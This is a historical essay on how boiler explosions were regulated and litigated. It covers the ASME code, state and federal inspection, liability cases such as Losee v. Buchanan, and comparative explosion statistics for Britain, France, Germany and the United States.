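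According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and other critics thought the code too complicated. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, wrote to the society in 1914 protesting "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accusing the society of trying to sabotage his company. Railway managers wanted different inspection requirements from those for stationary boilers.

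The railways largely got their way. The society's code, *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*, left out locomotives, which Congress had by then put under federal inspectors. The code kept its pressure limits despite the manufacturers' protests. Parker's complaint about state control had some substance, since the society expected legislatures to adopt its rules, although it could not force any state to do so.

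The first edition of the ASME boiler code was dated 1914 but came out in 1915, and it had 114 small pages. By 2001 the code had more than 16,000 larger pages, and over 800 volunteers worked on it, according to ASME.

The ASME is a society of engineers and cannot fine anyone who ignores its boiler code. States made the code law in two steps. First, the legislature passed a boiler act that gave a board or department the power to make rules. That body then adopted the ASME code for new boilers. After that, an owner in the state could not lawfully install a boiler that fell short of the code, unless it was exempt. By the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code by law.

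Each state also has to decide what happens when the society revises the code. In 2022 Alaska's rules still referred to the 2013 edition and Alabama's to the 2017 edition, an approach that leaves old requirements in force for years. The Canadian province of Alberta adopts new editions automatically, which lets a private committee change the law without a new government decision.

### Federal inspection of locomotives

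Locomotives are a useful test of inspection because a federal law brought almost all of them under it at once. Congress passed the Locomotive Boiler Inspection Act in February 1911 over the railways' objections, and created a bureau with 50 inspectors in the field. Each railway had to file its own inspection rules. The bureau examined 170 sets, from a country with about 2,200 railways, and nearly all were similar or identical to the rules of the Master Mechanics' Association, a trade body, so those rules became the basis of the federal ones. In 1915 Congress extended the Act from the boiler to the whole locomotive.

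The Federal Railroad Administration's *Inspection and Maintenance Standards for Steam Locomotives* (1998) describes the effect of inspection on boiler failures as "immediate and drastic". The inspection bureau claimed credit at the time. Aldrich's *Running Out of Steam* (2007) checked such claims against published and unpublished records and concluded that inspection did sharply reduce locomotive defects through the 1920s. A statistical model for 1923 to 1932 supported this but also suggested that the safety gains were expensive. Safety stopped improving after 1932.

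Aldrich attributes part of the gain to a reduction in "agency problems", the economists' term for cases in which one person relies on another whose work they cannot easily watch. A railway's managers depended on distant repair shops to keep engines in order, much as the mill owner of 1871 relied on an engineer who said he had cleaned the boiler. The managers learned from federal inspectors' reports what the shops had left undone. Aldrich found that the bureau won compliance mainly by stressing these benefits to the railways, which had fought the law.

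This is stronger evidence than a comparison of insured and uninsured factory boilers, because the railways did not choose whether to be inspected. Like the steamboat figures, it points to a real effect of inspection. It also suggests that inspection fairly quickly eliminates the faults inspectors can find, and then has little further effect. The results may not carry over to sawmills, because railways were large organisations with their own repair shops and could act on an inspector's report.

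### One inspector and one stamp

The ASME code set rules for building boilers, but each state still wanted its own inspector to confirm that makers had followed them. In 1919 state boiler officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to end this duplication. C. O. Myers, one of its early leaders, described it as the enforcement body of the ASME committee and gave its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

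The Board gave commissions to inspectors who met a common standard. A commissioned inspector checked the boiler at the maker's works, and the maker stamped it with a National Board designation and registered it with the Board. The registration fee was between 25 cents and $3, depending on the boiler's power. A state that recognised the commission could accept the boiler without sending its own inspector to the works. By 1924 the Board had 338 commissioned inspectors, 75 makers had permission to register boilers, and 20,000 boilers had been stamped. Brennan estimates that about 90 percent of the boilers and pressure vessels made in North America are now registered.

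Many of the inspectors worked for insurers, because states had few inspectors of their own and insurers already had engineers visiting boilers. In Maine, for example, one bill before the legislature required the state's labour commissioner to give a boiler insurer's inspectors certificates of authority as "special inspectors" whenever the insurer asked. A later bill, *Legislative Document No. 186*, defined an "authorized inspector" as someone who worked for a company licensed to insure boilers in the state. When an owner bought insurance, the insurer's inspection also satisfied the law.

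Alaska works in much the same way, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*, a guide to the laws of each state and province. The state accepts an insurer's inspection in place of its own, and the insurer must file a report within 15 days. Insurers must also tell the state when they suspend cover because a boiler is dangerous, which British insurers in the 1870s did not have to do. The state can then deal with the boiler, although, as in Britain, this depends on the insurer sending an inspector.

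### States without a boiler law

Some states did without a general boiler law until long after most industry had changed to electric power.

| State or province | Boiler law | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta | 1898 | New law in 1994 |
| Massachusetts | 1907 | Rules open to petition twice a year |
| Alaska | 1955 | Law amended in 1999, rules in 2018 |
| Alabama | 2000 | Rules in force from February 2004 |
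| South Carolina | 2005 | |

Alabama was the first state to require steamboat inspections, in 1826, but it did not pass a law for boilers on land until 2000. In South Carolina, several bills had failed before an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis, on 30 March 2005. His family attended hearings to press for a new bill, which passed that year, and the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors (2005) thanked them.

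These dates overstate how long unsafe designs stayed on sale. A maker who built to the ASME code for customers in Ohio or Massachusetts had little reason to build a worse boiler for Alabama, so states without a boiler law still got much of the code's benefit. Inspection did not spread this way, so a boiler could leave the factory in good condition and then rust for thirty years in a state where nobody had a duty to inspect it.

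A law may also leave out many of the boilers in the state. Alabama exempts boilers on farms, in private houses and in small blocks of flats, as well as those covered by federal workplace safety standards. It also exempts insured boilers used in manufacturing, which leaves the inspection of factory boilers largely to insurers. Alaska applies its construction rules to farm boilers but does not require anyone to inspect them once they are in use. Threshers and other portable machinery were a regular part of Hartford's list in 1880, but more than a century later farm owners still had the fewest duties in both states.

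### The St. Louis exemption

Missouri's boiler law does not apply in cities that regulate boilers by their own ordinance, as St. Louis does. On 3 April 2017 a pressure vessel exploded at the Loy-Lange Box Company, a cardboard maker in the city. The vessel held hot water for the steam system at about 100 psi. The blast killed an employee and threw the vessel through the roof of a laundry business about 520 feet away, where it killed three more people.

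The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) that corrosion had thinned the bottom of the vessel to 0.012 inches at its thinnest point, where the steel should have been at least 0.22 inches thick. The company had known about corrosion there since 2004. When the vessel leaked in 2012, a repair firm replaced only part of the bottom and left a ring of thin metal around the patch. The ring gave way five years later. The vessel was leaking again on the morning of the explosion, but the staff started it up anyway.

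Several organizations could have caught the fault. The city's code required its officials to make annual inspections of every pressure vessel, "as thorough as circumstances permit", but Loy-Lange had never registered this one, so the city did not know it existed. Officials would probably have noticed it if they had come each year to look at the steam generators beside it, but they made only four visits in the vessel's 20 years of service. The repair firm held a National Board certificate, and an accredited private inspection agency approved its work without noticing the thin ring. Loy-Lange's insurer, FM Global, never inspected the vessel, citing the city's code, although the code did not forbid insurers to inspect.

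The city office had too few inspectors. An employee told the investigators that the office gave priority to home furnaces because faulty ones had poisoned people with carbon monoxide, and because factories had to employ licensed engineers to run their boilers. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that after the explosion the city defended its system by saying that licensed engineers constantly inspected the equipment. Loy-Lange had three licensed engineers, who could watch the gauges but could not see corrosion inside a closed vessel. They also worked for the company that chose to keep the vessel running.

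State rules might not have saved the vessel either. Missouri required an external inspection of pressure vessels every two years and let the inspector decide whether to ask for an internal one. A state inspector would also have had to know the vessel existed. The exemption had more effect on the quality of inspections. The National Board had published an inspection code since 1946, with guidance on measuring corrosion and setting the time between inspections, but St. Louis had not adopted it or any other standard for boilers in use.

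The city changed its ordinance in 2018 to let private agencies inspect, but then began inspecting only when an owner asked. It had 794 boilers and pressure vessels on its register, and the law required each to be inspected every year, but it recorded only 590 inspections between July 2018 and April 2022. A new ordinance that requires commissioned inspectors to follow the National Board's code took effect in November 2025, more than eight years after the explosion (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2026).

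## Who paid when a boiler exploded

A boiler explosion destroyed the owner's boiler and often part of the building. It could also injure or kill workers, neighbours and passengers, or destroy their homes. British and American courts mostly applied the law of negligence throughout the nineteenth century, so owners usually had to compensate victims only if the owners' carelessness had caused the harm. The alternative, strict liability, would have made owners pay even if no one had been careless.

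### British workers and the three defences

A worker could in principle sue a careless employer, but Bartrip describes three defences that defeated most claims.

- **Common employment.** A worker could not recover damages if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the injury. If a boiler attendant put a brick on the safety valve and the explosion killed a weaver upstairs, the mill owner could blame the attendant and pay nothing.
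- **Accepted risk.** A worker who knew of a danger and stayed in the job had agreed to bear it. On this reasoning William Dunn, the engineer at Pittsfield who thought his boiler unfit but went to work anyway, had accepted the danger.
- **Contributory negligence.** A worker whose own carelessness had helped to cause the accident lost the whole claim, even if the employer had been more careless.

To get past these defences, the worker had to show that the employer had been personally negligent. In a large firm this was seldom possible, because the owner rarely had anything to do with the boiler.

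The law did little more for the families of the dead. Until 1846 a coroner's jury could impose a deodand, a fine equal to the jury's valuation of the object that had killed someone, and the money might go to the family. In 1840 the factory sub-inspector Charles Trimmer told MPs of a £10 deodand on a steam engine after a boiler explosion. He added that juries rarely imposed deodands on machinery.

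In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let a family sue if the victim could have sued had he survived. A dead worker's family therefore faced the same three defences. A boiler maker told the select committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". John Ravenhill, an engineer who testified to the committee in 1871, knew of no case brought against a steam user under the Act.

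The committee rejected compulsory inspection but wanted to make owners much easier to sue. It proposed abolishing the defence of common employment and making owners responsible for the competence of their employees and the soundness of their machinery. After an explosion, the owner would have had to prove that the cause was beyond his control. This would have helped victims greatly, since an explosion often destroyed the evidence they needed. But the bills based on the report failed.

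### Compensation without proof of fault

The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 allowed workers to sue over defective machinery if the employer, or the person responsible for keeping it sound, had been negligent. A family now had a reasonable claim after an explosion caused by neglected corrosion. But employers could still use common employment as a defence when an ordinary fellow worker had been careless, which probably covered many cases of wedged valves and low water. The Act also capped damages at three years' earnings.

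The Trades Union Congress had long campaigned for the 1880 Act, and that Act was one reason union MPs backed the weak Boiler Explosions Act two years later. They expected the official inquiries to show who had been negligent, so that the injured could sue.

Under the Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897, employers in the trades it covered, which included factories, mines and railways, had to pay for accidents at work even if nobody had been careless. A death cost the employer three years' wages, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300, and a disabled worker received up to half pay. Parliament extended the Act to farm workers in 1900 and to most other jobs in 1906.

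American courts also accepted the three defences, and the states replaced them with workers' compensation from 1911 onwards. New York had passed a compulsory law in 1910, but its highest court struck it down the next year, ruling that making a blameless employer pay took his property without due process of law. The state had to amend its constitution before it could pass another. Wisconsin's law survived, and most states had one within a decade, although Mississippi did not until 1948. In exchange for compensation, workers usually gave up the right to sue their employer. Many states required employers to buy insurance or show that they could pay, which Britain did not do in 1897.

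These laws mattered most for explosions like the one at Brockton in 1905, where inspectors agreed that no known test could have found the crack. The families had little hope of winning a claim under negligence law. A few years later, most families in their position would not have had to prove that anyone was at fault.

### The Schuylerville explosion

Workers' compensation did not cover people outside the factory. The leading American case on harm to neighbours began in Schuylerville, New York, where the Saratoga Paper Company cooked straw for paper in a rotating iron boiler. The boiler was seven feet across and nearly thirty feet long, and weighed about 27,000 pounds with its fittings. On the night of 13 February 1864 it exploded and flew some 300 feet through five or six stores, shops and houses belonging to a neighbour, Harvey Losee.

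*Losee v. Buchanan* (1868), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, which ranks below the state's Court of Appeals, gives the fullest account of the facts. Witnesses said that no one had ever known a larger boiler of its kind, and some experts thought its size had caused the explosion. It had leaked, and one of its ends had already failed once. The company had reduced the pressure from 120 psi because its engineer, Goddard, had advised against running the boiler above 110. Even at 110 psi, the steam pushed on each end with a force of about 610,000 pounds.

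Losee sued the company, two of its directors (Coe Buchanan and Daniel Bullard) and the boiler's makers, the Clutes. At the first trial, Justice Potter ruled that the company and its directors had to pay whether or not they had been careless, and dismissed the claim against the makers. An appeal court reversed the strict liability ruling. At the second trial, the jury found the company negligent but cleared the two directors. Losee appealed again, and the case reached the Court of Appeals in January 1873, nearly nine years after the explosion.

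Potter, who sat on the second appeal, still thought strict liability was right. He reasoned that making paper by steam was lawful, but throwing a boiler onto a neighbour's land was not, however carefully the company had run it. He thought that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should fall on the one who set the cause in motion. Here that was the company, because it had chosen to use the boiler.

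In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), the Court of Appeals rejected this. Earl, who wrote the opinion, answered the main arguments for strict liability in turn:

1. An earlier case had made a canal company pay, without proof of negligence, when its blasting threw rock at a house. Earl replied that flying rock was the necessary result of blasting, whereas a boiler owner who took proper care did not cause an explosion by any direct act.
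2. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English courts had recently held that anyone who keeps something likely to do damage if it escapes does so at his own risk. Earl said that this contradicted American cases on burst dams and spreading fires, which required proof of negligence.
3. American courts already required proof of negligence when an accident injured a person. Earl thought it illogical to protect buildings better than people.

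These arguments rested on Earl's view that someone harmed by a neighbour's boiler was compensated by sharing in the general good and by having the right to install a boiler too. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote. That exchange is fair between people who impose similar risks on each other, but Losee's shops and houses put nobody at the paper mill in danger. The argument about consistency is stronger, although a legislature could also make the law consistent by extending strict liability to cover injuries to people.

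The decision cleared only the two directors, so Losee's verdict against the company stood. He may have pursued the directors for so long because the company could not pay, but the judges did not say in their opinions whether it could.

### The maker's duty

The claim against the Clutes, who had made the boiler, ended the same day. In *Losee v. Clute*, the New York Court of Appeals had to assume, as Losee's evidence tended to show, that the makers had built the boiler badly out of poor iron, knowing that it would stand near houses and shops. They also held shares in the paper company. But the company had tested the boiler, accepted it and run it for about three months. The court held that the makers then owed Losee "no duty whatever", because a builder answered only to the customer who had hired him. The trial judge had refused to let Losee show that the flying boiler had killed two people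 in a house, and the court agreed that their deaths were irrelevant.

Together, the two decisions meant that a neighbour whose house was wrecked because of a hidden manufacturing fault could lose against both the owners and the maker. The jury had heard about a "cold shut" in one end of the boiler, a flaw that forms when two streams of molten metal meet without fusing. The judge told the jurors that the owners were not liable if the flaw had caused the explosion and no known test could have found it. The maker was not liable to the neighbour even if careless work had produced the flaw.

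The same court closed most of this gap in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. It had sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a maker must take care if a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. The law imposed this duty whether or not there was a contract.

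Cardozo did not overrule *Losee v. Clute* but confined it to "its special facts", pointing out that the paper company had tested the boiler itself, so the makers' own test was not the final check. A boiler maker whose customer ran a fresh test could still cite the case. Courts had already weakened the older rule, and in one of the cases Cardozo relied on, the manufacturer had to pay after a restaurant's steam-heated coffee urn exploded. New York's middle-level appeal courts both helped and hindered the new rule, according to the law review article *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026). Even under Cardozo's rule, the injured person had to prove that the maker had been careless.

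### Steamboat passengers

On paper, passengers had the best legal position. Under the presumption of negligence that the U.S. Congress created in 1838, the owner of an exploded boiler had to prove that nobody had been careless, much as the British committee proposed in 1871. An owner who failed to employ enough skilled engineers was also responsible for all damage an explosion did to passengers' property. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour.

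Few passengers sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the poverty of many steamboat owners, who could not have paid damages.

When the U.S. Congress rewrote the law in 1852, it tied liability more closely to inspection. Owners owed full damages for an explosion caused by breaking the Act's rules or by "known defects". If an inspector ordered a repair in writing and the boat sailed without it, the owner was liable for any harm to passengers from that defect. If a river steamer's engineer warned that damaged machinery made it unsafe to go on and the captain went on anyway, the captain and owners were strictly liable for resulting injuries, however careful they had been.

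Some courts still recognized the presumption of negligence after the 1852 Act, although Langlois and colleagues write that the Act dropped it at the owners' urging. The Act did not mention the presumption and repealed only earlier provisions that were inconsistent with it. In 1853 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Steamboat New World v. King* and held the owners liable, even though the injured man was travelling free. In 1870 a Cincinnati court ruled in *Curran v. Cheeseman* that the 1838 clause "has not been repealed" and that owners who had met every requirement of the Act could still be liable for carelessness. New York's judges likewise refused to treat an inspector's certificate as conclusive proof that a boiler was sound in *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co*.

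Another federal law, passed in 1851, helped shipowners more. It let them limit what they owed to the value of the vessel after the accident plus the earnings of the voyage, if the loss had happened without their knowledge. A boat with a burst boiler might be worth very little. On 14 August 1893 the boiler of the *Annie Faxon* exploded on the Snake River in Washington State, killing and injuring passengers and crew. Five weeks later its owner and the company leasing it asked a federal court to limit their liability, according to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Oregon Ry. & Nav. Co. v. Lawton* (1896). The law gave owners a reason to avoid learning about defects in their boilers. Today's U.S. Code still makes owners liable to passengers for a "known defect in the steaming apparatus", and no longer lets them limit that liability.

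### Whether liability made owners careful

Many opponents of inspection believed that the cost of an explosion would make owners careful. In 1855 government officials told a coroner that a large company was unlikely to allow accidents it could prevent, because accidents were so expensive. Bartrip points out that mine owners had used the same argument, and Parliament had regulated mines anyway.

Lawsuits have this effect only if victims can sue, prove fault and collect the money, and if owners expect all of this when they decide how to look after a boiler. Few British workers could afford a case, and the three defences defeated most who could. Victims could prove fault when someone had left a trail of warnings, as the engineer had at Schuylerville, but this was much harder when the cause was a hidden flaw or the attendant had died. British juries, drawn from the middle classes, tended to acquit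 industrialists in criminal cases despite "the clearest evidence". American steamboat owners often had no money, and the 1851 limit on liability could protect those who did.

Liability alone gave owners little reason to pay for inspection, even if they expected to lose every lawsuit. In the 1860s about 6 British boilers in 10,000 exploded each year, or one explosion per boiler about every 1,700 years. Insurers charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler, or £8,500 for 10,000 boilers. If inspection cut the rate from 6 explosions to 2, a generous assumption, each explosion prevented cost about £2,100. The average explosion killed one or two people. At £300 each, the most an employer had to pay for a death under the 1897 Act, the deaths would have cost the owner about £440. Even doubled to allow for the injured, that is less than half the cost of prevention. An owner with a mill above the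 boiler had much more to lose from damage to his own property, which helps explain why many bought inspection even though so few victims sued.

The explosion records also provide little evidence that liability alone reduced explosions. The 1838 Act, which combined strong liability clauses with weak inspection, had no clear effect on steamboat explosions. Britain recorded 36 explosions in 1880, before the Employers' Liability Act took effect, and an average of 38 a year from 1881 to 1885. The Act may still have helped, because the number of boilers was growing and the inquiries that began in 1882 probably found some explosions that would previously have gone unrecorded. Deaths fell after 1880, but most of the fall in explosions since 1870 came before the Act.

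### Why insurers wanted owners to be liable

The companies that insured and inspected boilers opposed compulsory state inspection but were happy for the law to hold owners responsible. In 1869 Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company suggested that the government warn every owner that he would be liable for injuries if he did not have his boiler inspected by a company like Hiller's. Bartrip concludes that the 1871 committee's proposals matched the views of the inspection bodies and would undoubtedly have brought them more business.

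If an owner had to prove that an explosion was beyond his control, a recent report from an outside inspector would have been excellent evidence. Fairbairn told the committee that once a boiler had been inspected, neither its owner nor the inspecting body could be blamed if it exploded. For much of the century, insurance against claims by the public was considered contrary to public policy, so insurers probably stood to gain more from selling inspections than from covering claims. Trade unionists suspected that the companies opposed certificates for boiler attendants for a similar reason, saying the certificates would raise wages and reduce the sale of policies.

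In 1879 the *Bradford Observer* proposed that if a boiler exploded after its insurer had neglected to inspect it, the insurer should pay for all the real damage, even if the policy covered less. The committee's main proposals had not made inspectors liable in this way.

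## How far safety kept up with the spread of steam

Between 1882 and 1892, a boiler in the United States was about nine times as likely to explode as one in Germany. Fressoz gives explosion and death rates for four countries, taken from French official statistics and American works on engineering, insurance and steam power. The last column divides one rate by the other.

| Country, 1882–92 | Explosions a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
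|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Britain and France had almost the same explosion rate, but French boilers killed twice as many people. One likely reason is that from 1882 British owners had to report explosions that hurt nobody, so the British count includes more small ones. Deaths are harder to overlook, so death rates are the fairer comparison. Germany had the lowest death rate, and the American rate was about twenty times as high.

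### How reliable the rates are

Each rate depends on how many boilers a country had. Germany surveyed its boilers in 1879, and the French mining administration kept its own statistics. Britain still had no proper count in November 1902, when Parliament ordered a report on boiler accidents on land with a column for the "estimated number of boilers in use".

The British figures are also inconsistent. Bartrip's yearly totals for 1882–85 average 39 explosions and 31 deaths. Using the insurers' estimate of 120,000 boilers in the late 1880s, that is 3.3 explosions and 2.6 deaths per 10,000 boilers. The death rate is close to the one in the table, but the explosion rate is much lower than the table's 4.9. For the table's rate to be right, either Britain had only about 80,000 boilers or owners reported many more explosions after 1885.

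Babcock & Wilcox reported 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and 198 in 1887, and said the ten-year average was about the same. A rate of 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers would imply that the country had between 85,000 and 99,000 boilers, fewer than Britain. That count may be too low, which would make the true rate lower. But the United States would have needed about 375,000 boilers, three times the British estimate, to match Britain's rate. Unrecorded explosions would widen the gap, so the American rate was almost certainly the highest of the four, though by how much is uncertain.

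### What keeping pace means

The number of explosions in a year is the number of boilers in use multiplied by the yearly explosion rate per boiler. Safety keeps pace with adoption only if that rate falls fast enough to offset the growth in use. If the number of boilers doubles, the rate has to halve to keep the number of explosions level.

The steamboat estimates by Langlois and colleagues show both outcomes. Multiplying their travel figures by their explosion rates gives the number of explosions on the western rivers.

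| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.0795 | 4 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 0.0079 | 16 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 0.0022 | 5 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.0022 | 6 |

From 1825 to 1852 the rate of explosions relative to travel fell by 90 percent, but travel grew fortyfold, so there were four times as many explosions. This helps explain why owners could point to progress while the public could still demand a law. In 1853, the first year under the new inspection law, travel rose by 13 percent and the rate fell by 72 percent. That year was unusually good, and there were 10 explosions in 1854, but the annual number never returned to 16 in the years up to 1860.

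In France, boiler safety did not keep pace with the spread of steam between the 1860s and the 1880s. In the 1860s France had 25,000 engines and about 6 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year, or about 15 explosions a year. By the 1880s it had 60,000 engines and a rate of 4.8, or about 29 explosions a year. The rate would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the number of explosions steady, but it fell by 20 percent. These totals are approximate because they treat each engine as one boiler.

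Britain did better after 1870. Recorded explosions fell from 48 a year in the 1860s to 39 a year in 1882–85, and deaths fell from 71 to 31, even though the country had more boilers by then.

The earlier British record is less clear. Harm certainly grew between about 1840 and 1869, but the evidence does not show that harm per unit of power did. Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the horsepower of fixed engines, which would mean that steam was becoming more dangerous for each unit of power. He adds that the early horsepower figures may be too high and that this would strengthen his point, but it would weaken it, because a lower starting figure means that horsepower grew faster. Bottomley's higher estimate of horsepower in 1870 and the better recording of deaths over the period weaken it further.

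### Coverage

Coverage is the share of all boilers that an inspection scheme reaches. If *c* is the coverage, the overall explosion rate is:

overall rate = *c* × inspected rate + (1 − *c*) × uninspected rate

In the 1860s inspectors covered about 20 percent of British boilers. The rate was 2 per 10,000 for insured boilers and 6 for all boilers, so the rate for uninspected boilers was 7 ((6 − 0.2 × 2) ÷ 0.8). By the 1880s insurers covered about half of all boilers. If neither rate had changed, the overall rate would have been 4.5 (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7), close to the 4.9 in the table for 1882–92.

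At that point half of all boilers were uninspected, and they accounted for 3.5 of the 4.5 explosions. Halving the explosion rate among inspected boilers would have cut the overall rate only to 4, while inspecting half of the remaining boilers would have cut it to 3.25. On the same figures, inspecting 96 percent of boilers would give a rate of 2.2, the same as Germany's. German law required inspection of almost every boiler, so wider inspection may explain Germany's lower rate, but Germany differed from Britain in other ways too.

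The calculation assumes that owners who joined an inspection scheme were like those who did not. Witnesses told Parliament in 1870 that the firms paying for inspection were already careful. If these firms' boilers would have had a rate of 3 without inspection, then inspection reduced their rate by a third, from 3 to 2. If it did the same for the less careful owners who joined later, their rate would fall from 7 to about 4.7. With half of all boilers covered, the overall rate would be 5.3 instead of 4.5, and full coverage would lower it only to about 4.1.

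The observed 4.9 lies between these two predictions and does not show which is closer. The bias could also run the other way, since a neglected boiler has more faults for an inspector to find. But British insurers could not force owners to repair those faults.

### How long the rules took

Each delay in the table starts when boilers were in wide use. An "effective rule" here means the first rule to require regular inspection or testing that could find a worn boiler, except for American factories, where it means the first state law to set up a board with power to write technical rules.

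| Case | In wide use by | First rule | Effective rule | Nearly complete coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | late 1830s | 1823 (about 15 years before) | 1880 (about 40 years after) | 1880, in law |
| Prussia | no early count | 1831 | 1856 | 1856, in law |
| American river steamboats | 1825 | 1838 (13 years) | 1852 (27 years) | 1866 (41 years) |
| British factories | 1817 | 1882 (65 years) | 1902 (85 years) | 1902 (85 years) |
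| American factories | 1869 at the latest | 1860s, in a few states and cities | 1907, in Massachusetts (38 years) | early 2000s (over 130 years) |

The dates for wide use are rough. American factories had many boilers well before 1869, when Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* reported hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water and called their supervision almost worthless. The delays shown for American factories are therefore minimums. In France, "complete" coverage meant only that every owner had to arrange an inspection, and twenty years later outside associations were inspecting just 30 percent of boilers.

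A country that regulated boilers early did not necessarily get effective rules early. France acted before steam had spread, but its mining engineers inspected only the outside of boilers, and it took 57 years to require internal inspections. The American steamboat law was weak at first, but Congress fixed it within 14 years. Congress had authority over all the rivers, and its inspectors could stop a boat from carrying passengers by refusing a certificate. No single authority covered American factories, so coverage had to grow state by state.

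### What started reform and who resisted it

Most boiler laws followed an explosion, but the death toll does not explain which explosions led to action. An explosion in Britain killed 29 people in 1862, yet Parliament passed no law on factory boilers for twenty years. After an explosion in Mannheim killed one man in 1865, local businessmen founded an inspection society within a year. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought that lawmakers responded more to shocking disasters close to home than to calculations of risk. That fits Britain, where explosions were scattered across many trades and towns.

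France adopted a national boiler safety rule without having had an accident of its own, because boilers had caused a dispute over property. Wealthy Parisians feared that steam engines would lower the value of their houses, while manufacturers needed to stay in the city because moving goods overland was expensive. The rule let the government offer something to both groups.

In Britain manufacturers objected that inspectors would violate private property, that any technical rule would soon be out of date, and that owners already had good reason to avoid explosions. In the United States most opponents of the 1852 steamboat law were Democrats, although two Democratic presidents, Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren, had supported regulation. Opponents of earlier bills had cited the constitutional protection of property. Owners on the east coast tended to oppose regulation, while those on the western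 rivers wanted a new inspection system, partly so that the government would pay for the inspections.

The British inspection bodies improved safety but opposed making inspection compulsory. Bartrip concludes that the Manchester association almost certainly delayed government intervention by offering a private alternative. By the calculations above, going from half to full coverage would have reduced explosions by between a fifth and a little over half. The government also caused part of the delay, because neither of the two departments that might have run an inspection service wanted the job.

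### The boilers that every system missed

Inspection reached large plants in industrial towns first. In the United States, many sawmills stood in remote forests and used poor machinery with little supervision. In France, the portable engines that farmers used for threshing were less safe than factory or ship boilers because they were inspected less and maintained less regularly. Small, scattered boilers also cost insurers more to inspect, so a fair premium was higher for the owners least able to pay it.

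Fressoz names sawmills as one reason for the high American rate, but they can explain only a small part of it. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, according to Scientific American. Without those 47, the rate would still have been about 14 per 10,000, almost three times the British one. Fitch blamed the unusually fast growth of American industry and a national habit of hurrying, which affected how Americans built, installed and ran boilers. Fast growth is a plausible cause, since it meant many owners and attendants were new to steam. The habit of hurrying is harder to test, and Fitch offered no figures for it. The United States also had no national design rules for factory boilers.

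### Whether rules slowed invention

British manufacturers had some evidence that rules could backfire. In 1820 the City of London stopped a gas company from dumping liquid waste in the Thames. The company switched to a dry purification method, which left its customers with dirtier gas. The French thickness rule also gave boiler makers no reason to buy stronger metal.

Other rules encouraged invention. American inventors received almost no patents for steam gauges before 1850 and about 30 between 1850 and 1860, and Langlois and colleagues write that the 1852 law sped up the adoption of gauges. Not every patent leads to a useful device, and some of these may predate the law, but there is no sign that the law held inventors back. In France the search for a safety standard drew leading physicists into the study of steam.

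The way lawmakers wrote a rule mattered. If a rule required a gauge, an inventor could profit by designing a better one, but a French boiler maker earned nothing from a better alloy. The Evans guard on American steamboats shows the risk of officials choosing a single patented device to meet a general requirement.

### Why explosions became rarer

The best evidence that law reduced explosions comes from American steamboats and locomotives, because inspection reached many of them at once and owners could not opt out. Steamboat explosions fell in the first year of the new system, and Fitch noticed a decline in locomotive explosions within a few years of federal inspection. In Britain, explosions fell from 66 in 1870 to 36 in 1880, before Parliament had passed any law on factory boilers, so legislation did not cause that early decline.

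Private insurance is a better explanation for that fall, because insurers covered a growing share of boilers at the time. But it can't explain all of it, since careful owners were more likely to buy insurance and boilers were improving too.

British makers began using mild steel in 1865, but it could reduce explosions only as owners replaced their old boilers. Marten knew of many boilers that had worked for twenty, thirty or even fifty years. If the average boiler lasted 25 years, about a third of those in use in 1865 would still have been at work in 1882. Steel could therefore explain a gradual decline in explosions, but not the sudden fall in steamboat explosions. It also doesn't explain the differences between countries, since American makers were using steel by 1891, when one of them built the boiler that later exploded at Brockton. Marten argued in 1870 that even a well-made boiler would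 become dangerous with age. He worked for an insurer that sold inspections and stood to gain from this argument, but the corroded plates he collected support it.

Bartrip suggests that better education and more investment in skilled workers may also have made attendants more careful. Low water and overloaded valves caused nearly two-fifths of the explained explosions on Marten's list, and skilled attendants could have prevented many of these. But Britain did not require factory boiler attendants to hold certificates at any point during this decline. In America, the same law introduced licences for steamboat engineers and yearly boiler tests, so we cannot separate their effects using the figures. Better medical care may explain some of the fall in British deaths, but it could not have prevented explosions.

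Workers saw the problem partly as one of authority. A steamboat mechanic cited by Fressoz had carried out dangerous manoeuvres on the captain's orders and wanted the right to refuse. Fressoz also reports that explosions rose and fell with the economy, because owners worked their boilers harder and put off repairs when trade was good. This supports the mechanic's view that the person at the boiler often did not control the risk. Weaker trade later in the 1870s may therefore explain some of the British fall after 1870. The effect of workers' pressure on the explosion rate is hard to measure because it came mostly through legislation, and lawmakers often gave workers less than they asked for, as they did with British unions in 1882.

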